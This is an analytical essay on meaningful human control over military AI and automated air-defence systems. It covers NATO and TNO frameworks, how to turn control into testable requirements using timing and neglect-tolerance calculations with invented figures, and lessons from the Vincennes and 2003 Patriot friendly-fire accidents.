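Christopher Miller, who evaluated the workshop, complained that little of this advice was specific to AI. Most of it would still make sense if "autopilot" replaced "AI". The engineers who designed airliner cockpits in the 1980s could have followed the same advice, which was to help the pilot instead of replacing him, keep him informed and warn him before he lost control.

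What researchers know about boredom, workload and trust still applies to people who operate AI systems, so the complaint that this guidance repeats old advice is less damaging than it sounds. The console with one word and two buttons, for example, would have been a poor design without AI. Most work on meaningful human control has come from philosophy, law and AI. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, argues that this work has underused the consistent theories, models and methods of human factors and cognitive engineering, and that it is still unclear how to turn meaningful human control into design requirements that anyone can verify. If that is right, repeating old advice is useful because designers haven't followed it yet.

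Miller had still identified a gap. Engineers can list the conditions in which an autopilot will disconnect, but nobody can write a complete list of the conditions in which an image classifier will fail. It may fail on a drone with unusual markings and show no sign of trouble. Language models pose a different problem because they can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so making them say more could leave users worse off. The panel did give some advice on AI that keeps learning, where the gap is widest.

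### The 17 methods and the bowtie

The research group HFM-330 had much more time than the workshop. Boardman and McNeish thank fifteen members by name, including Miller. The members come from seven countries and work for government laboratories, universities, research institutes and a research company. None is listed under a combat unit or a weapons manufacturer. Unless members had served themselves, the group had to learn from outsiders how a crew behaves during a raid.

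NATO released the group's final report on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The opening chapter classifies control by whether it is exercised in real time or beforehand, by one person or several, and directly or indirectly. It also divides AI into generations, starting with planning, search and control algorithms, followed by deep learning and then generative AI. This partly answers Miller's complaint, because the designer's problem changes from one generation to the next. If the label HOSTILE comes from a fixed speed limit, the console can display the limit and the operator can see why the track crossed it, but a deep network has no such limit to display.

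The group identified 17 potential methods for keeping people in control, which Nordic Defence Sector describes as ranging from design guidelines to metrics for situation awareness and training for organisations. Guidelines affect what the manufacturer builds, while metrics measure whether operators of the finished console understand what is going on around them. Using both lets a project check whether its guidelines worked and gives it guidance on fixing any problems it finds. The group stresses that there is no universal solution, and it wants stakeholders to take part from the early stages of development.

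The 17 methods are "potential" ones that experienced people consider promising, and the group hopes they will form the basis for further research into practical solutions. A buyer could reasonably ask a contractor which of them it plans to use, but a contractor using twelve won't necessarily deliver more human control than one using five.

The methods range in scale from a single screen to a whole organisation, and the group offers a "holistic bowtie model" to show how they interact. According to GovCon Exec's summary, the model links human-machine systems, organisations and societies with larger systems such as Earth and space. Safety engineers use the same name for a diagram with an accident in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) presented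 an earlier version of the group's model, which aimed for a dynamic balance between people and AI-based systems in society and the environment.

To use the model at the base, a designer would start with the operator and her console and work outwards. The gun shares the sky with the base's own drones, so the tower and the flight schedule are part of the same larger system. The commander who questions every Stop is part of the organisation, and the law that makes him answerable comes from the society beyond it. A designer who traces a mistaken shot outwards may find that the cheapest remedy is a data link from the tower, and that a better display would have helped little. But the model doesn't measure anything, so it can't show whether the link would prevent more mistakes than a longer countdown would. A firm with a contract for one console also can't change the outer parts of the model, such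 as society and space, so it can use them mostly as a reminder of whom to consult.

### Control through a system's lifetime

HFM-330's lifecycle framework is easier to use because it assigns work to stages that every project already has. Boardman and McNeish describe it based on the group's 2024 draft. Organisational culture, the operational environment, law, policy and doctrine influence all the other stages. Politicians and military leaders routinely revise many of these, so somebody has to keep checking how each change affects human control. For example, if the base receives new rules on when it may fire, the console's default settings may need to change.

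Design and development has the most obvious effect on what people will be able to do. The team analyses the tasks, divides them between people and machine, and writes the requirements. Boardman and McNeish suggest treating the loss of human involvement as a risk to manage like any other. Regular reviews of the division of work, the design and the results of usability tests would inform the assessment of that risk. This would take little effort, and managers have to answer for the items on a project's list of risks, which is seldom true of principles. At the base, the list might include "operator accepts every label without checking", with a named engineer responsible for reducing that risk.

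Testers normally check whether a system complies with its requirements and with regulations. Under the framework, they also assess whether the human role suits the intended uses and how the system works in combination with others. For example, an operator who manages well with one gun may lose track of events when the console is also linked to a jammer and a second gun.

Commanders as well as operators then go through training, rehearsal and mission planning. This preparation has to fit the particular threat, terrain and legal situation, so a crew that trained over desert would need to prepare again before defending a port. During the mission, people control the system by intervening, by limiting where, when and how it may act, or by changing how much it does on its own.

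In the last stage, the debrief, people ask whether the system is working as intended and whether crews are using it as intended. This matters most just after a system enters service, after its makers retrain the model, and when it moves to a new environment. At the base, officers could compare each night's labels with what the objects turned out to be. Even if an operator had accepted 200 labels in a row, all correctly, the officers would still want to know whether she had looked at any of them, because the next label could be wrong and the drone friendly.

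The stages repeat. When an enemy brings in a new type of drone, engineers may have to redesign and test the software quickly in the field. Boardman and McNeish accept that reassessing human control during an operation will be challenging, and they list it among the problems that need more work, along with systems made up of other systems. In such a system, two operators might each have good control over their own guns while nobody controls what the guns do together, for instance when both fire at one drone and another gets through.

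Boardman and McNeish also discuss an alternative from Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues, and consider it perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the research literature. It is a grid with governance, socio-technical and engineering measures on one axis and the periods before, during and after deployment on the other. Planners can spot gaps more easily on the grid because they show up as empty cells, but NATO's stages are easier to put into a project schedule.

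### Organisational culture

Both frameworks cover culture, the part of their advice that designers can do least about. Boardman and McNeish call for a culture that supports accountability, where people can report misuse and ethical concerns, and can report mistakes and losses of control early enough for someone to deal with them. A later workshop came to a similar view about headquarters staff. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026) lists cultural adaptation, knowledge of the system, trust and training as essential for "true teaming".

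The commander at the base shows why this belongs in human factors guidance. He asks operators to explain every Stop but never an Accept, so they learn that pressing Accept is safe for their careers. No improvement to the display will change that, and neither will a reporting form if the people who fill it in have to explain themselves to the same commander.

Designers can help a little by making the console record how many seconds the operator had for each decision and what was on her screen, so that a reviewer can examine the Accepts as closely as the Stops. They could also add a button for marking a doubtful track, which would let her raise a concern in a second and explain it later. A commander could use the console's record to blame her after an accident, so the base would need to decide in advance who may see it and for what purpose.

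The experts say much less about how to recognise a good culture. A buyer can't put "supports accountability" into a contract and test for it. The number of reported mistakes is a crude indicator, and a low number can be a bad sign, because a busy base that reports no mistakes for a year is probably not reporting them.

### The National Academies' alternative

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, used a different method for *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned the study. A committee led by Mica Endsley, who described the automation conundrum, reviewed the published research topic by topic and listed what researchers still had to find out about each. Outside experts reviewed the draft, as is usual for the Academies' reports.

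Much of the Berlin panel's advice concerns topics that the committee listed as gaps in knowledge. These gaps include how people and AI can share situation awareness, how much a system should reveal when time is short, how trust in an AI teammate develops, how human and machine biases affect each other, and how to train and measure the team as a whole. The panel told designers to have the machine state its confidence, but the committee's list implies that nobody yet knows the best way to do so for a crew under pressure.

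The panel's answer is more useful to a designer with a deadline, who has to put something on the console. The committee's answer is a better guide to how much to trust the result. The committee also distinguishes transparency, which lets a user follow the system as it works, from explanation, which usually looks back at how it reached a result. That distinction would help at the base, because an operator with eight seconds needs transparency and can wait until the debrief for an explanation.

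### What agreement among experts is worth

These groups agree on a good deal, including involving users early, training commanders as well as operators, and paying attention to the whole life of a system. But their membership overlaps. Miller evaluated the Berlin workshop, belonged to HFM-330 and sat on the National Academies' committee. Six of the ten people who wrote the bowtie chapter are also listed as HFM-330 members. Boardman co-wrote the exploratory team's paper, then joined the research group and co-wrote the bowtie chapter. This overlap isn't improper in a small field, and it keeps the vocabulary consistent, but it means that the same recommendation in three documents may come from one person's view.

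How a panel gathers opinions can also affect its guidance. In a public discussion, a fluent speaker can sway the group, and colleagues may let a doubtful point pass out of politeness. To avoid this, researchers can use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. That would show how many of them really want a chatty co-pilot, and how strongly, but not whether they are right.

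NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* summarises a NATO symposium with 180 participants from 28 countries, which ended with a call for robust metrics of meaningful human control. Without such metrics, a panel can't check its past advice or learn which of its recommendations failed. For example, someone who recommended a confidence figure in 2021 may never hear whether it helped any operators.

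Experts are much more reliable when they criticise a particular design. A handful of them could look at the console at the base and see within minutes that the operator has no reason to press Stop, and a project team could get that review before building anything. They could also raise questions the team had missed, such as what happens when a friendly drone loses its transponder. But only an experiment could show whether adding "60 per cent" to the screen would lead operators to stop more mistaken shots or would only make them hesitate over the correct ones.

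## Turning human control into requirements that can be tested

A panel of experts can tell a project team that the console at the air base is bad, but contract requirements must specify what would be good enough. To write them, a designer needs an account of which features of a system give people control over it. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several such accounts, some closer than others to something a tester could measure.

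### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises. The tracking condition requires the system to act in line with the reasons and intentions of the people it serves. The tracing condition requires at least one person who can control the system and is morally responsible for what it does.

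The gun at the base fails the tracking condition. The commander wants to shoot down enemy drones, but the gun responds to speed, size and a missing transponder reply. When one of the base's own drones comes back with a dead transponder, there is a good reason to hold fire, but the gun's behaviour doesn't change. A tester could check for this with pairs of trials that use the same radar return. In one trial the flight schedule lists a friendly drone due at that minute, and in the other it doesn't. If the system proposes to fire both times, it isn't tracking the reason to hold fire.

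Tracing is harder to test because control is spread among several people. The engineer who trained the classifier knows which drones it confuses but not when the base flies its own drones. The commander knows the flight schedule but has never seen the error rates, and the operator sees only one word on a screen. All of them may be doing their jobs properly, yet none knows enough to take responsibility for the shot.

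Neither condition requires anyone to operate the weapon directly, so the theory has the advantage of allowing for weapons that people control mainly through planning. Its main difficulty is deciding whose reasons the system should track. For automated cars, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged reasons on a "proximity scale". Proximal reasons, such as a driver's, concern how the system carries out a strategy, and distal reasons, such as a society's values, concern why it adopts that strategy. At the base, the operator's wish to cancel one engagement is proximal and the state's duty to spare civilians is distal. A designer can use the scale to make sure nobody's reasons are missing, but it offers no rule for choosing between conflicting reasons.

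Calvert and colleagues have also tried to quantify tracing. Their method for automated driving, published in 2024, assesses how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a score. A score would help a buyer compare two consoles, but it could go into a contract only if different assessors independently gave the same console roughly the same score.

Calvert's 2025 framework applies to any autonomous system. It divides the system into components and relates them to people, organisations and processes at different distances from the technology. He criticises Kwik's weapons framework for concentrating on the operator and leaving out others who influence the weapon. At the base, Calvert's framework would also cover the tower, the officer who plans the flights and the firm that retrains the classifier. But he derived his principles by combining existing literature, and he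 expects people in each field to work out the detailed conditions. A designer could use the framework to identify whom to ask about the countdown, but not to decide how long it should be.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini get closer to a requirement with "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will be and how it will work, and the "then" part sets the human control it needs. The options include boxed autonomy (prior control), supervised autonomy (supervisory control) and denied autonomy, in which a person controls every critical event. A rule for the base might be that if the sector includes the village road, the gun may not fire without the operator's approval. A tester can draw a sector across the road and check whether the console enforces the rule.

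### Coactive design

In 2014, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues set out coactive design, an approach to building robots that work alongside people. They argued that people and machines depend on each other within a task, so a designer who only assigns whole tasks to one or the other misses most of what the design has to provide. They named three properties that make this dependence manageable. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictability means that each can rely on what the other will do when planning its own actions. Directability means that each can influence the other's behaviour.

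The designer breaks the job into small steps. For each step, she records whether the machine can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help, or can't do it at all, and whether a person could help. Then she repeats the analysis with the person doing the step and the machine helping. For example, the classifier can decide whether a track is friendly, though not reliably, and the operator could make that decision more reliable because she can look at the flight schedule. The design must therefore let her see that the transponder reply is missing, know that the gun won't fire before the time shown, and mark the track as friendly without the software undoing the mark two seconds later.

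A team could test each property on a mock-up before the classifier is finished. For observability, testers freeze the screen at random moments, cover it, and ask the operator what mode the gun is in and what evidence it has. For predictability, they pause a simulated raid, ask her which track the gun will engage next, then resume the raid and compare her answer with what the gun does. For directability, they tell her to protect one track and check that the gun does not engage it for the rest of the trial.

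Coactive design is therefore much more useful than tracking and tracing for designing a console. It helps less with judging whether the console is being used for the right purpose, because a crew could observe, predict and direct everything about a gun that someone had aimed at an ambulance. The designer also has to decide what score on these tests is good enough. Time isn't one of the three properties, although an operator needs time to observe, predict and direct.

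### Team design patterns

TNO uses patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines share work in a recurring situation. Each pattern shows who does what, when the work changes hands, and what strengths and weaknesses to expect. Van Diggelen (2019), in *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, introduces them with a naval example. Small craft start moving towards a warship. Some are probably fishing boats, a faster one is probably an attack craft, and there is probably a drone overhead. He contrasts two simple responses to such situations. One is that battle is too fast for people, so the weapon must be autonomous. The other is that states should prohibit all autonomous weapons.

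Patterns help a team look for arrangements in between. On the ship, the software could sort the contacts while the crew decides about each one, or it could handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to the crew. The second arrangement is attractive at the air base too. If 12 tracks appear and the software handles the nine it classifies with the most confidence, the operator has four times as long for each of the other three. But she would not get to review a friendly drone that the classifier labels hostile with high confidence.

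A good pattern includes that weakness, so the team can argue about it before anyone writes code. But the team can't use the pattern to tell a good version of an arrangement from a bad one, because the same diagram would describe both a console that gives the operator 14 seconds and one that gives her two.

### Filling in a blank

The sample requirements in Boardman and McNeish go further than these theories. Besides the one on time, they require that the operator have enough information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the present situation and the likely future situation in which the system will act without supervision. The operator must also be able to predict the system's behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]". Once a project has filled in the brackets, its tests will usually involve real users in a live or simulated setting.

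A few of the samples are nearly ready to use. One requires a system to let trained people constrain its effects, for example by time, place or permitted action, and a tester can check in minutes whether a console accepts a limit on its sector. But almost every sample refers to an "appropriately trained" person, without brackets, and that phrase needs a definition as much as the bracketed ones do. A crew with six months' practice will need less time than a crew with a week's, so a contractor could meet a time limit by testing with the more experienced crew.

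This example, with invented numbers, shows how a project might fill in the time requirement. Suppose the base buys interceptor missiles for drones that fly too fast for the gun. The radar detects such a drone 25 seconds before impact, and the software takes three seconds to classify the track. The interceptor must launch no later than eight seconds before impact.

25 − 8 − 3 = 14 seconds for the operator

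The project's requirement is "With one track on screen, the system shall leave enough time for 90 per cent of trained operators to check the track and act on their decision." Testers run simulated attacks, some with friendly drones, and find that 90 per cent of trained operators finish within 18 seconds. The system fails because it leaves them only 14.

The 18-second figure does not show how many operators would finish within 14 seconds, which the buyer will want to know. Response times usually cluster together with a long tail of slow ones, and a log-normal curve is often used to describe them. On that curve, if 90 per cent of operators finish within 18 seconds, about 69 per cent finish within 14 when the median time is 12 seconds, but only about 31 per cent do when the median is 15. Testers should therefore report all the times, not just the one in the requirement.

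The tests also need enough operators. If 29 people take the test and all succeed, the project can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of similar operators would succeed. If one person fails, the project needs a total of 46 people, with no other failures, to reach the same confidence. Having three sergeants take the test ten times each can't replace testing 30 people, because it shows only how those three perform.

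### What it costs to find four seconds

The table shows the effect of each change on its own, again with invented figures.

| Change | Seconds available | Seconds needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the drone 29 seconds before impact | 18 | 18 | A stronger or additional radar, and more false alarms |
| Classify in one second instead of three | 16 | 18 | Less data for each label, so more mistakes |
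| Show the track while the software is still classifying it | Up to 17 | 18 | More interruptions from birds and clutter |
| Launch as late as four seconds before impact | 18 | 18 | A faster interceptor, debris nearer the base, and less chance of a second shot |
| Improve the display and training | 14 | 14, if it works | New trials, and a risk that operators save time by checking less |

Earlier detection is harder than it looks because radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance. To see the same drone 16 per cent further away, as this change requires if the drone's speed is constant, a radar needs about 1.8 times the power or an equivalent improvement in its antenna or receiver. If a ridge hides the drone, more power will not help, and the base would have to put a sensor on the ridge.

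A faster classifier can't solve the problem alone, because even an instant one would give the operator only 17 seconds. Showing her the track during classification recovers the same three seconds, so a team can't count both gains. Showing the track early is probably the better option, because she can check the flight schedule while the software works. The team would then have to save only one more second, perhaps by putting the schedule beside the track, and would need experiments to test whether that display saves enough time.

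A project could also change what happens when the operator runs out of time. If the interceptor holds fire until she approves, the base may lose a hangar when she decides too late, whereas an interceptor that launches unless she objects may shoot down a friendly aircraft. She has 14 seconds in both cases, so changing the default doesn't meet the requirement. But the default affects who is harmed when the requirement isn't met, so the choice shouldn't be left to whoever writes the software.

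The easiest remedy is to rewrite the requirement so that 60 per cent of operators is enough. That is sometimes reasonable, for instance if nothing friendly ever flies at that speed. Otherwise, the project will have changed the requirement without helping the operators.

None of these changes is enough for a raid. If four drones arrive together, the operator has three and a half seconds for each, but giving each track the full 18 seconds would take 72. People would have to exercise some control before the raid.

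### The limits of prior control

The commander could close the northern sector to friendly aircraft from dusk until dawn and let the interceptors launch at any fast object there. She has an afternoon to make that decision, with the flight plans and a lawyer at hand, so the 14-second limit no longer applies. But the base can then no longer fly north at night, when its patrols may be most useful. A friendly drone with broken navigation may also stray into the sector, and nobody would have time to save it.

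Boardman and McNeish consider prior control meaningful only if people allow in advance for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies. They add that prior control puts a greater burden on the rest of the system's lifecycle and on the network of people who share responsibility. Testers therefore have to measure how well the commander can predict what the interceptors will do. They could ask her to set her limits, then show her 20 situations she hasn't seen, including jamming, a stray airliner and a friendly drone off course, and ask how the interceptors will respond to each. If she is often wrong, she did not know what she was authorising when she set those limits.

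TNO's *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) suggests going beyond limits on place and time by giving the machine a "harm model", an approximate representation of the values and goals at stake. It accepts that people can't stay in the loop during a saturation attack, when more weapons arrive than the defenders can handle individually. For a predictable system such as the Goalkeeper gun, a set of rules may be enough. A more complex situation may need a mathematical model, which a team of officers, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and others would agree on beforehand and then test on many situations.

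A simple harm model might treat an injured refugee as 100 times worse than a damaged building. The system would hold fire whenever the chance of injuring a refugee was more than a hundredth of the chance of the drone damaging a building. People can inspect and dispute such a rule before the mission, and it doesn't leave the decision entirely to whoever is on duty, which Elands and colleagues regard as an advantage. But the rule depends on the machine estimating both chances correctly, even in smoke, at night, or when an enemy is trying to mislead it.

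Their example shows how quickly this becomes difficult. Refugees are walking towards a UN compound while dozens of small drones carrying grenades approach it. The commander uses pictures from her own drone to shoot down only the drones that aren't above the refugees. Then she loses the pictures. She can keep shooting and risk hitting refugees, cease fire and let the drones through, or switch the counter-drone system to automatic. The automatic mode still receives her drone's information and avoids targets above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

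She chooses automatic, which seems right because the first refugees are about to reach the compound and have no immediate shelter there. Soon after, she hears that rocket artillery is gathering in the village, and she must decide whether to stop countering the others and send her drone to look.

The weakest part of the proposal by Elands and colleagues is their conclusion that the operator must take over if the machine's models don't cover a new situation. The commander switched to automatic because she could no longer see the refugees, so taking over would return the decision to someone with less information than the machine. Someone also has to notice that the models no longer fit, and a machine with an incomplete model may give no sign of it. A design that relies on this handover should meet the same test as the interceptor, which compares the number of seconds left with the number trained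 people need to understand what is going on.

### How long a system can be left alone

The time budget covers a single decision. Other systems at the base, such as robots that patrol the fence and report intruders, run for hours, and one person looks after several of them. The designer has to know how often that person must attend to each robot.

Robotics researchers use the term "neglect tolerance" for how long a system can be left unattended before its performance falls below a threshold. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) uses neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy and defines "robot attention demand" as how much of the user's attention the robot takes up. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses neglect tolerance to work out when an operator has enough free time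 to manage other robots as well.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the probability of a patrol robot behaving acceptably *t* minutes after its last check is 0.99e^(−0.01t). It starts at 99 per cent and declines by about one per cent of its value each minute. If the base wants at least 95 per cent, the limit comes when:

0.99e^(−0.01t) = 0.95

t = 100 × ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 4.1 minutes

If a check takes one minute and restores the robot to 99 per cent, the operator can spend the 4.1 minutes on other robots, one minute each. The most she can supervise is therefore:

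(4.1 + 1) / 1 = 5.1, or five robots

Researchers call this number fan-out. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* defines it as the number of robots one user can operate at once. It rises when robots can be left alone for longer or need shorter interactions. Fan-out is the inverse of attention demand, the share of the user's time that each robot takes up. In a search-and-rescue experiment in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't, so each robot would take up about 43 or 60 per cent of the person's time, respectively. Since a person can only operate a whole number of robots, planning raised the practical limit from one to two.

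Five robots is an upper limit for the base, and small changes lower it. It falls to three if the operator needs half a minute to remember where each robot is and what it was doing. The limit also depends on the robots being alike and working separately. Crandall and Cummings (2007) say they concentrate on identical robots doing independent tasks at a distance from the operator. Patrol robots work independently on a quiet night, but when someone cuts the fence, three of them may call the operator within the same ten seconds, and an average of one visit every few minutes no longer describes her workload.

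A robot's neglect tolerance changes with its circumstances. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) points out that researchers often treat it as fixed, although performance also depends on how complex the situation is and how long people have already neglected the robot. If a dust storm makes the probability fall ten times as fast, the 4.1 minutes become 25 seconds, and one person can look after only one robot. A staffing plan based on calm weather would leave the base short of operators during such a storm.

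Setting the threshold for each robot separately creates a further problem. With five robots and a regular round of one-minute checks, each robot's chance of behaving acceptably stays above 95 per cent. But when the operator finishes checking one robot, the other four have gone one, two, three and four minutes without a check. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five are behaving acceptably is about 86 per cent. A requirement for the whole patrol would have to account for the roughly one-in-seven chance that at least one robot isn't.

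### Miller's ethical version

Christopher Miller has suggested an ethical version of neglect tolerance. It would measure how long people may leave a system alone before the probability that it behaves ethically falls below an acceptable threshold. The idea is appealing because it gives a designer one quantity for setting both a moral limit and a staffing plan. It also applies to prior control, since a commander who authorises a weapon for six hours is claiming that it tolerates six hours of neglect.

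The same formula applies to an armed robot, but a 95 per cent threshold would be far too low. If the base required 99.9 per cent from a robot that starts at 99 per cent, the neglect tolerance would be zero. Nobody could leave the robot alone at all, and watching it more often wouldn't help.

High thresholds are also very hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a system behaves acceptably at least 95 per cent of the time, testers need 59 independent trials without a failure. To be equally confident of a 99.9 per cent threshold, they need about 3,000. They must repeat the trials for each interval of neglect and each set of conditions that matters. Most of the trials would have to be simulations, so the results would depend on how closely the simulated villagers resembled real ones. Testers must also agree on what counts as a failure. Two military lawyers may disagree about whether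 a shot was proportionate, and if they disagree in one case out of 50, nobody can measure a failure rate of one in 1,000.

The smooth curve may be wrong as well. An armed robot left at the gate becomes less likely to act ethically because its surroundings change while nobody is checking that its orders still suit them, not because time passes. The road outside may be empty all morning and fill with children when school ends, so the probability may hold steady for hours and then drop sharply in five minutes. A designer would do better to have the robot call the operator when people appear on the road than to have the operator look every four minutes. The designer should keep the timer too, in case the robot fails to recognise the children.

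## Lessons from accidents and from AI systems in use

A project team that sets a time limit for operators needs to know how long real crews have had and what they got wrong in that time. Accident inquiries are among the few sources of this information. Two accidents, neither involving modern AI, are especially relevant to the console at the air base because in both a computer tracked aircraft for a crew who had at most a few minutes to decide.

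### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined data from radar and other sensors and displayed it to a team in the combat information centre. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, with comments from two of his superiors. Fogarty's team could follow the flight almost second by second because Aegis had recorded its radar data and many of the buttons the crew pressed.

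The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The radar detected the plane 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as regional orders required for every track that came from Iran.

Three minutes later, the identification supervisor reported that the aircraft had sent a military transponder code, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The Airbus never sent that code. The supervisor's instrument read replies from a range that he had to set by hand, and the setting didn't change as the aircraft moved. He left it on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew away, so he may well have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. The code appeared only briefly, but another crew member tagged the track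 "F-14" on the large screen that the captain used, and the tag stayed.

One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. By then one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the consoles. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, an operator began to report that it was descending, and Rogers decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report. The Airbus had actually been climbing since take-off and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit.

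The operators' consoles showed the correct altitude as a number, next to the course, speed and range, but the large screens couldn't show altitude in real time. Rogers's adviser on air threats could have read it on the console in front of him, but he said he had no reason to doubt the people reporting it. A single reading doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing, so someone has to remember the last one and subtract. Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator who reported the descent was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

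The screen also misled Rogers by drawing the civilian air corridor as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. He thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, but a display with the corridor's edges would have shown that the aircraft was well inside.

According to Fogarty, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, put the real time for the decision at less than a minute, because the gunboats had most of the captain's attention until the end. Crist's figure is more useful to designers, because a team that tests a console on operators with nothing else to do will overestimate how much time a crew has.

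Rogers had plenty of control on two of NATO's six dimensions. He was free to hold fire, and had already done so once, and no missile could leave the ship until he turned a key. The worst failure was in understanding the situation, since he believed a climbing airliner was a diving fighter. The identification supervisor didn't understand what his instrument was reading, or predict how it would behave when the atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far. Time was also short. A designer could have prevented part of this by making every identification show its source and age, such as "F-14: one transponder reply, three minutes ago", which would have given Rogers more reason for doubt than "F-14" alone.

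### A new display for the Navy

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed Fogarty's report and visited a mock-up of the Aegis consoles. He recommended more human engineering of the displays, so a captain could pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between screens. He also wanted the Navy to examine ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators.

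The Navy then set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain that the Navy was also responding to the opposite mistake. In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless, and American sailors died when it attacked. A display that only made crews slower to fire would therefore not have solved the problem.

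The researchers started by studying how officers already made decisions. In 14 real incidents, they found 103 judgements about what was going on. Officers made about 87 per cent of these by recognising a pattern they had seen before, and the rest by working out a story that explained the evidence. The officers seldom compared several courses of action.

The next step was a baseline experiment with existing displays. Six pairs of officers, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 important contacts plus background traffic. Hutchins and colleagues counted the errors that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment, and found an average of 14, ranging from nine to 22. The officers took only about half of the actions that their rules of engagement required.

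Only two of the errors were wrongful engagements. Both involved Mirage fighters, and the researchers counted them as errors because the officers had skipped steps such as identifying or warning the aircraft. No officer repeated the shootdown of an airliner, but officers in the baseline tests did confuse track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and some remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. These mistakes make it harder to blame the Vincennes error on one agitated operator.

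The team designed a display for these problems, concentrating on presenting information the ship already had in a form that people could use. They chose not to automate the decision or filter the data heavily.

| Difficulty for the crew | What the new display offered |
|---|---|
| Telling a climb from a descent | A plot of the aircraft's past height and range, and an arrow for the altitude trend |
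| Judging who could hit whom | The weapon ranges of both sides, drawn on the same plot |
| Remembering which warnings had gone out | A chart of planned actions, with the best time for each and a record of those taken |
| Sticking to a first impression | A list of evidence for and against the current assessment, with missing data and assumptions |
| Concentrating on one track for too long | A row of buttons that changed order as priorities changed |

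The list of assumptions is the most original feature. For example, a crew that treats an aircraft as a threat may be assuming that it carries a weapon. Once the display shows this assumption, the captain can send a friendly aircraft to check.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested an early version of the decision support system with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new display added, for 32 runs in all. With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then. Teams also took significantly more of the required defensive actions in time. They talked less because they no longer had to ask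 each other for basic data, and fewer of their clarifying questions were about speed and altitude.

These are good results for a display the officers had only just learned to use. They rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of seven, and observers saw them looking at it in 66 per cent of the one-minute samples. They liked the text-heavy parts less, and the researchers later dropped a panel of coloured squares that compared a track with typical threats.

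Morrison and colleagues could not measure what each part contributed, so the test doesn't show whether an altitude arrow helps by itself. The clearest improvement in what teams did was that they defended themselves more promptly, which would have helped the Stark. How often they warned aircraft or illuminated them with radar did not change significantly. Officers thought the list of evidence would help them avoid shooting at friendly and neutral aircraft, but the test didn't measure whether it did. A designer can reasonably copy the display of trends, which addresses an error that occurred both at sea and in the laboratory, but experiments have not shown that it prevents shootdowns.

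### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. A third battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar.

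According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Tornado was returning to Kuwait on 23 March when its flight path met Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft also did not reply to the battery's identification signal, so the Patriot crew saw a missile symbol coming towards them. They had about a minute to respond, and they shot the aircraft down in self-defence. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily check with anyone who had more information.

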